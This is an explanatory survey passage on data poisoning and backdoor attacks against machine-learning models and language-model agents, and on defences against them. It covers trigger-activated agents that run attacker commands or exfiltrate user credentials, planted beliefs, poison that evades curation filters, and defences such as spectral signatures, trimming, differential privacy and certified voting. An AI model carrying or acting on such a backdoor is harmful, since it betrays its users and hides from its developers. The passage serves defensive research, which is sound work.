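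A backdoor that makes an agent attack its user must produce a specific action at the right time, while one that produces gibberish only has to disrupt the model's normal output. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a trigger meant to make a 4-billion-parameter agent run a command chosen by the attacker. After clean alignment training, the agent had 32 attempts at each test prompt, and the attack counted as a success if the agent ran the command at least once. With 0.1% of the pre-training text poisoned, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts, and with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, on 1.4%.

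Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than were in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The comparison suggests that the more complicated behaviour needs far more poison, but the evidence is thin. The result at each of the lower poisoning rates comes from a single training run, and the attack succeeded less often at 0.01% (0.8%) than at 0.0005%, despite using 20 times as much poison. The researchers also used the weaker of their two triggers, a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The stronger trigger, ordinary text that could appear in the user's own request, succeeded on 92.7% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but they didn't test it at lower rates.

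In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a higher threshold in fine-tuning. Their agent worked normally until the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, and then also sent the user's credentials to the attacker. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

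Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never installed the backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data. From about 1,000, installation became common. Near the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance. Across four runs with the same data and almost identical training loss, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, so a developer who monitored only the loss would not have noticed the backdoor.

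Clean examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that adding clean data does not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples, though they too varied the amount of clean data only about fourfold.

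### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, as in subliminal learning, in reply to prompts that included a particular user's name. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. After training on the mixture, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a question included the name, and never when it didn't.

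Longer training doesn't explain this. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps, the student still never answered in German. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Let s be 1 if an example is a number task and 0 if not, let t be 1 if it contains the trigger, and suppose the model learns the strength of the German habit as

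y = a·s + b·t

In every poisoned example, s, t and y are all 1, so the data establishes only that a + b = 1. Training tends to favour small parameters, and according to the researchers, this leads the model to associate German mostly with the task (a) rather than the trigger (b). When an ordinary question contains the trigger, s is 0 and the small b has little effect. The clean lists, where s = 1 but t and y are 0, push a towards 0, so b has to rise towards 1.

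The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In an experiment with handwritten digits, 500 poisoned images made a small classifier misread other digits bearing the trigger 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images without the trigger raised this rate to 60.5%.

The clean data has to resemble the poison, since unrelated instructions and answers weakened the effect. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. One test used obsolete bird names to make a model write like someone from the 19th century. The model did so in 77.3% of answers after training on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, but in only 7.7% after training on 100 poisoned examples with the same total amount of data.

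This may help explain why the attacks on fine-tuning worked so well. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included a harmful request that had no trigger and was refused, and Pallakonda and colleagues made each poisoned conversation from a clean one. In both cases the clean data taught the model that its response should depend on the trigger. Clarke and colleagues worked only with fine-tuning and a small image classifier, so their results don't show whether similar clean documents strengthen poison during pre-training.

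### Planting beliefs

A planted belief affects everyone who asks about the subject, so the attacker doesn't need to get a trigger into anyone's prompt. A tile maker, for example, might want chatbots to recommend its tiles over a rival's.

Graf and colleagues measured this kind of poisoning with text that praised one company over another. They described the poison as a share of the training data, but the larger models were trained on more text, so their results can also be compared by the amount of poison. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more often the poisoned model favoured the praised company than a clean model of the same size did. The token counts are calculated from the size of each training set.

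| Parameters | Share poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

Before instruction tuning, similar amounts of poison had similar effects on both models, even though the larger one was trained on about 11 times as much text. This fits the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training text. But the effect keeps growing with more poison, so there may be no clear threshold for instilling a belief, as there is for producing gibberish. The averages cover only three pairs of companies, and the larger model lost most of the effect during instruction tuning.

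Zhang and colleagues found that planted beliefs survived alignment training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their models were trained on 100 million poisoned tokens, about twice as many as the largest model in the newer experiment at the same 0.1% poisoning rate, and their alignment training used different data. Either difference could explain why their planted beliefs survived better.

Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) found in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* that adding even a small amount of false medical information to The Pile, a popular collection of training text, could produce models that endanger patients. They also counted how often different medical concepts appear in The Pile. Depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. A rarely mentioned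 medicine may be an easier target, because the model trains on few true documents that contradict the false ones.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as fixed links between items, such as a medicine and the disease it treats. If an answer claims that a medicine treats a disease and the graph has no such link, the claim fails the check. The check requires no access to the training data or knowledge of what the attacker planted, and it can also catch errors that poisoning didn't cause. But a true claim missing from the graph could also fail. The method suits medicine better than questions like which tiles to buy, because experts have already recorded many medical facts in this form.

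### Are larger models easier to poison?

The same poisoned data usually affects larger models more. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* is a good test of this because its agents, which come in three sizes, were all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. With the stronger trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples on models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, and the trigger caused more than twice as many errors in the 3-billion-parameter model as in the smallest.

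Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned several families of models on poisoned data and found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster (*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, 2024). *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned a hidden behaviour much more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

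Not every result fits this pattern. Bowen and colleagues found that larger versions of Google's Gemma-2 were probably harder to poison than smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to context extraction, but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. They also cite Rando and Tramèr as finding no clear link between a model's size and its vulnerability to poisoned preference data.

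Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as models grow, even though their own attack worked about equally well at every size. A larger model trains on more text, which gives an attacker more places to put the same 250 documents. The extra text helps the attacker only if it comes from sources they can reach. For example, buying more books to train on doesn't help an attacker who can only plant documents on the web.

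Larger agents kept their backdoors better through alignment training, while Graf's larger models lost more of their planted preferences. One possible reason is that clean training examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger and so do little to remove the backdoor, whereas a preference between two companies affects ordinary answers that the training can change. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the two experiments also used different training data and measures of success.

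None of the pre-training experiments described here used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, because training larger models from scratch is expensive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies that already train very large models could add harmless backdoors to their own data at different rates, then check which remain at the end of training.

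## Can poisoned data be found before training?

Screening a training set, or data sanitisation, can remove much of the crude poison, but no method researchers have tested catches every kind. It assumes that poisoned examples differ from clean ones in some way the developer can measure, such as their effect on accuracy, their distance from similar examples, or how a network represents them. Hashes don't help, because they show only whether a file has changed, not whether it was harmful from the start.

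"Before training" can be misleading, because some methods first train a model on the suspect data, use it to find the poison, and then train a second model on what is left.

### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

Nelson and colleagues, who attacked the SpamBayes filter with dictionary emails, also proposed a defence. The defender trains a small filter on trusted mail, trains it again with one new email added, and compares the two versions on other trusted mail. If the new email causes noticeably more mistakes, the defender rejects it before it reaches the real filter. This requires training an extra filter for every email, which takes little computation for SpamBayes, since it only counts words, but a great deal for a neural network.

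A dictionary email should fail this test because it raises the spam score of thousands of ordinary words. An email written to block one rival's bid would probably pass because it hardly affects how the filter classifies other mail. Most backdoors also preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a later defence by Jin and colleagues that uses accuracy differently. The defence assumes that training on backdoored examples doesn't help a model classify clean ones. This is reasonable if the labels are false, but a correctly labelled photograph of a bird with a trigger in the corner can still help a network learn to recognise birds.

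### Removing outliers

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two simple filters for data with two categories. With μ_y for the centre (the average) of category y and μ_−y for the centre of the other category, the filters keep an example x only if

- sphere: ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r, so x is close to the centre of its own category;
- slab: |(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s, so x is not too far from that centre along the line joining the two centres.

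The developer chooses r and s, for example to make the filter discard 30% of the data. Both filters can run without a trained model if the examples are already lists of useful numbers, such as word counts.

Such filters limit the damage but may not prevent it. The earlier spam filter sets its threshold midway between the average scores of good emails (2) and spam (8), and 25 emails with a score of 12 and the label "good" moved that threshold from 5 to 6. Suppose the developer discards any "good" email that scores more than 4 points from the true average of 2, and that this removes no genuine emails. The attacker can send 25 emails that score 6 instead. They all pass, the average for good emails rises to 2.8, and the threshold moves to 5.4.

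Steinhardt and colleagues worked out how much damage any attacker could do within such limits. Suppose there are n clean examples D and the attacker adds εn more, all from the set F of examples that the filter accepts. For any model θ, let

U(θ) = L(D, θ)/n + ε × (the largest loss ℓ(x, y, θ) of any example in F)

The first term is the average loss on the clean data, and the second is the most that the poison could add. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the victim's model can't have a higher total than θ on the same data. Its total loss, divided by n, is therefore at most U(θ), and the defender looks for the θ that makes this limit as low as possible. The search also produces a candidate attack, made of the worst example it finds at each step. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, the limit is a good estimate of the worst possible damage.

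With a filter that knew the true centres, the limit was low for images of handwritten digits (1 against 7) and for photographs of dogs and fish. The error rate stayed at or below 4% even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. Film reviews were much easier to attack, and adding 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The centres of the positive and negative reviews are close together compared with the spread of the reviews, so an example can do harm without being an outlier.

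In practice, developers don't know the true centres and have to estimate them from data that may contain poison. In the spam example, the attacker's emails would then pull the centre towards themselves. Emails that score 7 would raise the average to 3, which would let them pass and move the threshold to 5.5. In the digit experiment, the estimated centres still worked with up to 5% poison, but with 30% the attacker raised the error by 37 percentage points.

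The certified guarantee is approximate because it limits the loss on the training data, not on new data. It covers only simple models such as support vector machines. It also concerns average loss, so it gives almost no assurance against a backdoor or an attack on one photograph.

### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Raw photographs vary so much that adding a small trigger to one doesn't make it an outlier. Two methods from 2018 therefore train a network on the suspect data and examine its internal features. One of them, activation clustering, splits each category's features into two groups and treats an unusually small or distinct group as possible poison.

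Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a single direction in which the poison stands out:

1. The developer trains a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For each category, the developer runs every image x through the network and records its features R(x) from one of the later layers.
3. The developer subtracts the category's average, R̄, and finds the direction v along which the features vary most.
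4. Each image gets the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. The developer estimates the largest number of poisoned images that a category might contain, and removes one and a half times that many from every category, starting with the highest scores.
6. The developer trains a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The method works because the trigger predicts the attacker's label very reliably, so training tends to amplify the trigger's signal. If planes with a certain grey pixel are labelled "bird", the network represents them differently from real birds, and that difference can become the main direction of variation in the "bird" category. When Tran and colleagues applied the same calculation to raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

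Tests of the method used CIFAR-10, where each category has 5,000 training images, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one category. In the network trained on this data, the trigger usually worked about 90% of the time or more. After filtering and retraining, the attack's success rate was usually within a percentage point of what a clean network would give by chance. In the run where the filter missed the most, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, but they were too few to restore the backdoor. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92–93%.

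This filtering also removes many clean images. A developer who expects up to 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 removes 750 from each of the ten categories, or 7,500 in total. At least 7,000 of those are clean, about 14% of the dataset. CIFAR-10 is large enough to train on without them, but the merchant has only 4,000 photographs, and some kinds of tile may appear in very few.

Using spectral signatures also means the developer has to train twice. Li and colleagues list the method among the defences that come before training, but it comes before the training of the second network only. The first network may contain a working backdoor, so the developer should not deploy it.

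### Where these methods fail

Spectral signatures are harder to find at low poisoning rates. Let ε be the poisoned share of a category, μ_D and μ_W the average features of its clean and poisoned examples, and σ² a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The guarantee requires the averages to be at least 7.7σ apart at a share of 10%, and at least 24.5σ apart at 1%. The method may still work when the averages are closer.

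Some attacks also avoid leaving a signature. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported one such attack, soon after Tran and colleagues had described signatures as a property of all known backdoor attacks. Its poisoned images don't show the trigger, and their features are close to those of clean images. The researchers specified which category contained the 100 poisoned images and set the filter to flag 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of categories, and almost half of them for only one pair.

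Malware classifiers face a similar problem, because security companies train them partly on files that strangers submit. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2021), Severi and colleagues added triggers to correctly labelled harmless programs so that a classifier trained on them would mistake malware with the same trigger for harmless software. The poison was especially hard to remove when the trigger used values that are common in ordinary software.

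An attacker who knows about a filter can also design the poison to pass it. Koh and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, did this against filters based on nearest neighbours, training loss and the main directions of variation. They searched for the most harmful examples that stayed within the filters' limits. They also placed poisoned examples close together, because a nearest-neighbour filter looks for isolated examples and can miss a tight group. With 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that ignored the filters failed, so stopping those attacks does not show that a filter can stop an attacker who plans for it.

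### When a trigger looks like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that filters have a more basic problem, which is that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained network was more likely to classify any picture as a cat if they added a hat to it. But an unpoisoned dataset could also contain photographs of cats in hats.

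A dataset can contain a trigger that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers can make a CIFAR-10 classifier label a picture "deer". In the merchant's case, one maker's intact tiles might always arrive on blue pallets, and the classifier might learn to treat a blue pallet as a sign of intact tiles. The photographs alone wouldn't show whether the maker had intended this.

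Khaddaj and colleagues support this claim with examples and not with a formal proof. It doesn't make detection hopeless, but it means that every filter depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) measures how well a model does, on average, on examples with that feature and their given labels, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. A working backdoor has to take the model from failure without poison to success with it, so somewhere along the way g must rise steeply. An attacker could avoid a steep rise only by making the backdoor less effective.

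The researchers looked for the strongest feature by training 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and estimating how much each training image affected the result for every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another, and removed the 10% of images that appeared in such groups most often. For four of their eight tests, the table shows the percentage of images with the trigger that were classified correctly. This would be about 86% if the trigger had no effect.

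| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Jin and colleagues | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| False labels, 5% | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Clean-label, altered images, 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Clean-label, trigger only, 10% | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

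Activation clustering was largely ineffective in all of these tests. The poor results for spectral signatures against false labels seem to contradict those of Tran and colleagues, but the poisoning rates are not comparable. Tran's 5% was a share of one category, while the 5% here is a share of the whole dataset, so poison made up about a third of the target category.

The method of Khaddaj and colleagues was the most consistent, though Jin's did slightly better in six of the eight tests. Khaddaj's method also benefited from information that a real defender wouldn't have. In one test with 5% poison, it failed at first because every random half of the data already contained so many triggers that one more made no difference. The researchers knew which images were poisoned, so they noticed the failure and switched to smaller samples. They also removed 20% of the images in that test instead of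 10%. Few developers could afford the method's 100,000 training runs, even for a small model.

### What works on web text?

Developers of language models can't train a model once just to look for poisoned data. They rely mainly on curation pipelines, which are sequences of automatic filters that remove foreign-language text, duplicates and badly written pages. These filters run before training, but their designers built them to remove low-quality text rather than detect deliberate poisoning.

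Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four public pipelines and fed them output from Poison Fountain, the protest service that generates faulty text and code. The table gives the percentage of this output that the pipelines removed (the detection rate) and the percentage of similar genuine material that they removed (the false-alarm rate).

| Pipeline | Poison Fountain output removed | Genuine material removed |
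|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 6.4 | 5.0 (code from GitHub) |
| FineWeb | 87.0 | 99.7 (technical documentation) |
| C4 | 49.2 | 44.7 (technical documentation) |
| DCLM-baseline | 99.9 | 99.8 (technical documentation) |

FineWeb's filtering removed 87% of the poisoned text, but it removed an even larger share of the genuine documentation. Most of the poisoned text failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, which real manuals often break too. Among the faulty-code documents that the researchers had checked by hand, filtering barely changed the share with defects, from 66.5% to 65.2%.

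Rules about format are also easy to satisfy. The researchers copied the page layout of a blogger's home-made tarpit and filled it with generated nonsense. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of the pages when paragraphs ended in a full stop and 16.4% when they didn't. Filters trained to recognise good writing were no better at detecting errors. DCLM-baseline's classifier rated 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

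Data from three published poisoning attacks also survived the pipelines at rates similar to those of the clean originals, differing by at most 6.4 percentage points. Graf and colleagues similarly found that 7.2% of pages passed the filters with their original comments, and that replacing those comments with planted ones did not significantly change the rate.

Checking a document's claims would be better in principle. But when Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the defects, the models' agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92.

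Other filters look for text to which a language model assigns low probability. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two of them on poisoned fine-tuning data, which an attacker might offer as a way to improve a model's benchmark scores. One removed examples that had high perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. With a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poison in a set of exam questions, less than random selection would have caught. It caught none of the examples whose trigger lay in the meaning of the text.

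The other filter fine-tuned a model on the suspect data for two passes and removed the examples with the highest loss. It ranked the examples in almost exactly the wrong order, because the model had learned the poisoned examples so well that their loss was lower than that of clean ones. Removing the examples with the lowest loss would have worked in this test, but a developer wouldn't know in advance whether the poisoned examples would have high or low loss.

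The best recent detection results are for collections of captioned images. *TraceGuard* (2026), which compares examples across the whole collection, caught an average of 98.4% of the poison in 19 test collections, with 5.4% false alarms. Three rival filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the results don't show how well the method would work on web text or against an attacker who had studied it.

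Even a text filter that good could still let a backdoor through. If 250 surviving documents are enough for a simple backdoor, an attacker facing a 98.4% detection rate would need to plant about 15,600. That is much more work, but feasible for someone who can publish millions of pages. The filter would also discard 5.4 million clean documents out of every 100 million.

### Tracing a failure back to the data

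A developer who discovers a wrong answer after training has an input on which the attack worked, a clue that was unavailable to earlier filters. Tracing means searching the training data for the examples that caused that answer.

The merchant could do this by elimination. Suppose the classifier passes an obviously cracked tile, and the 4,000 photographs come from eight makers. The engineer retrains the last layer eight times, leaving out a different maker's photographs each time. If the classifier gets the tile right only when one maker's photographs are missing, the engineer divides those photographs into smaller groups and repeats the process. Training varies a little by chance, so the engineer has to run each test several times. The method can fail if two makers have each supplied enough poison to cause the error, because removing either maker's photographs alone doesn't correct it.

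A finer method gives every training example a weight for the answer under investigation. The tool that Khaddaj and colleagues used to measure features does this by approximating a model's output on an input z as

output on z ≈ sum of w_i over the training examples i that the model saw

If the output measures the model's preference for the wrong answer, the examples with the largest weights are the most suspicious. The developer can then remove them, retrain and check whether the error disappears. A large weight doesn't prove bad intent, because a legitimate but unusual photograph can have one too. Estimating the weights also takes many training runs, which is infeasible for large language models, so investigators have to use approximations that need less computation.

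Tracing poisoned data is harder when no one can see the whole training set. *UTrace* (2024) addresses this problem for organisations that train a model together while keeping their data private. A single developer may also lack the evidence if it deleted its training images after use. Downloading them again from the addresses in a web dataset's index won't reliably recover them, because an attacker who controlled an address could have replaced the poisoned image with a harmless one.

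## Can training be made to tolerate poison?

A developer who can't filter out all the poison can train the model in a way that limits the harm. Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but most guarantees cover only a small number of poisoned examples, and strengthening them usually makes the model less accurate.

### Ignoring the examples that fit worst

A trimmed loss leaves out the examples with the highest loss, so that a few that fit very badly can't pull the model a long way. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, developed a method of this kind called TRIM for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If the developer believes that p of the N training examples are poisoned, TRIM looks for the parameters θ and the set I of n = N − p examples that

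minimise L(D_I, θ)

where D_I is the training data in that set. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so TRIM alternates between the two unknowns:

1. It fits a model to n examples chosen at random.
2. It calculates the model's error on all N examples and keeps the n with the smallest errors.
3. It fits a new model to those n examples.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

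Suppose the merchant wants to estimate how many tiles in a crate will be cracked. Four honest reports give 2, 2, 3 and 3, and a false one gives 20. If TRIM starts with 2, 3, 3 and 20, its first estimate is their average, 7. Because 20 is furthest from 7, TRIM drops it and averages the four honest reports, which gives 2.5. If the false report were 3 instead, TRIM might keep it and drop an honest 2, but the estimate would still be only 2.75. Poison has to resemble the clean data to get past TRIM, which limits the damage it can do.

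Jagielski and colleagues proved a version of this. If the attacker adds αn examples to n clean ones, the best solution to the trimmed problem fits at least (1 − α)n of the clean examples with an average error of at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss of a model trained on clean data alone. For α = 20%, the limit is 1.25 times that loss. TRIM may not find the best solution, so the proof doesn't strictly cover its results.

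In experiments on house prices, loan interest rates and doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the error of a model trained without poison. Without a defence, a poisoning rate of 20% changed the median patient's predicted dose by 139% or more. But the attack targeted ordinary regression, and an attacker who planned for TRIM might do more damage.

TRIM also needs an estimate of how many examples are poisoned. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and gave TRIM estimates between 0 and 10%. Low estimates left poison in the data and high ones removed useful examples, and both increased the error. Their version, iTrim, searches for the best estimate, and they report that it worked well across 26 datasets. They also found that 2% poison reduced the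 rate of acceptable warfarin doses by 21%. The warfarin dataset's 59 contributors supplied an average of 1.7% of the data each, so one dishonest contributor could do most of this damage.

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) extended the idea to deep image classifiers, including some trained on backdoored data, by repeatedly retraining on the examples with the lowest loss. But backdoored examples can have a lower loss than clean ones, as in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, and trimming would then keep them.

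*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) describes a method based on the opposite assumption, that poisoned examples have lower loss than clean ones early in training. At that stage, the method tries to keep each example's loss near a set level and treats those that fall below it as suspects. Later, it trains the network to do worse on the suspects and better on the rest. Isolating 1% of the data was enough to remove a backdoor even when half the data was poisoned. But *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, reports some cases of the BadNets attack in which the loss on poisoned examples was no lower than on clean ones.

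### Limiting the effect of each example

Differential privacy, the noise-based method that protects sensitive training data, can also work against poison because it limits the influence of every example, however well or badly it fits. A randomised training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S)

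A small ε means that changing one example hardly affects the probability of getting any particular model.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out how much protection this gives. Let J be the attacker's expected cost, a number that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. If the attacker changes k examples, the cost remains at least

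J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) J(clean data)

With ε = 0.1, an attacker who changes one example can't reduce the cost below 90% of its original value. With 10 examples the limit falls to 37%, and with 50 it is below 1%. A simple backdoor can be planted in a language model with 250 documents, and at that number the limit is practically zero. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so at a fixed ε, collecting more clean data doesn't improve the guarantee.

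The attacks Ma and colleagues tried did less damage than the formula allows. Either differential privacy protects better than the theory predicts, or stronger attacks exist. Many practical methods offer a weaker guarantee, which allows a small probability δ that the limit fails. Under that guarantee, an attacker who changes enough examples might reduce the cost to zero.

For neural networks, the usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. It clips, or shortens, any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, gradients computed in the presence of poison tend to be longer than clean ones and to point in different directions. Clipping limits the length, and the noise reduces the difference in direction.

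*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) found that DP-SGD could stop several attacks even at settings where its privacy guarantee was trivial. The guarantee therefore can't explain the protection at those settings. DP-SGD did little against one strong attack on overall accuracy, though the paper calls that attack unrealistic. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) cites an argument by Jagielski and Oprea that the robustness may come from settings of DP-SGD other than the noise. In that case, a developer might get much of the benefit from gradient clipping alone, without the loss of accuracy that noise causes.

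That loss of accuracy can be severe. Geiping and colleagues tested differential privacy on CIFAR-10 against their gradient-matching attack, which targets a single photograph. Reducing the attack's success rate to below 15% lowered accuracy on ordinary images by over 20%, a trade-off few developers would accept.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certified defence proves that a particular prediction can't change if at most a stated number of examples are poisoned. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, achieved this for neural networks with a vote:

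1. The developer splits the training data into k parts. A hash of each example decides which part it goes into, so adding poison can't move any other example.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part, fixing the random choices so that the same data always produces the same model.
3. For each new input, all k models vote, and the category with the most votes wins.

Suppose there are 50 models, and 31 of them classify a photograph as a bird, 12 as a plane and 7 as something else. An attacker who adds one poisoned image affects one part, and so at most one vote. The worst case is that a vote for "bird" becomes a vote for "plane", which narrows the gap of 19 by 2. After nine such changes the vote is 22 to 21 and "bird" still wins. A tenth could make it 21 to 22. The photograph therefore has a certificate of 9. With n₁ and n₂ for the votes of the winner and the runner-up, and ties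 ignored,

certificate = ⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The proof assumes nothing about what the poison looks like, because it allows each poisoned image to control a whole model. Deleting an example also counts as one change, but altering one counts as two, because the altered version may land in a different part. A certificate of 9 therefore covers nine added images but only four altered ones.

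The guarantee is that the poison has not changed the answer, which may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors. If an input contains a trigger, the vote gives the same answer that models trained on clean data would have given for that input.

Levine and Feizi measured the largest number of changes at which at least half the test images were both correctly classified and certified. The table lists this number as the "median certificate" for MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a set of 39,209 German traffic signs.

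| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

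No certificate can exceed half the number of models, so a large certificate needs many models. But with more models, each gets less data, and their predictions start to differ. Digits are easy enough to learn from 20 examples that a vote of 3,000 weak models can withstand hundreds of poisoned images. Photographs are harder to learn, and on CIFAR-10 the best median certificate is 9 images out of 50,000, or 0.018%. The vote is also only 70% accurate, compared with more than 90% for an ordinary network trained on all the data. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues used 500 poisoned images on the same dataset. The vote might resist an attack of that size, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

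Levine and Feizi got much better results against attackers who can change only labels. Because the images can be trusted, every model can learn its features from all of them and use labels only from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models had an accuracy of 89.0% and a median certificate of 392 false labels. This method would suit the merchant if it distrusted the firm that labels its photographs, but not if it distrusted the tile makers.

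### Getting more out of the vote

Later researchers have improved the voting scheme. Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data, but its guarantee holds only with high probability. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), each example helps to train several models according to a fixed pattern, which strengthens the certificates. A run-off election has every model choose between the two leading categories, so models that first voted for other categories still affect the result.

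*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If the merchant's classifier needed 400 photographs to learn about cracks, a defence could tolerate only about ten poisoned photographs in a training set of 4,000. If the conjecture is true, splitting and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible. The most promising way to tolerate more poison would be to use models that need less data.

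This is discouraging for anyone training a large language model from scratch. A guarantee against 250 inserted documents requires at least 500 models. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those among 500 models would leave 520 million tokens each, which at their ratio of text to parameters is enough for only 26 million parameters per model. The developer would also have to run all 500 models to produce each token of an answer.

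### Certified fine-tuning

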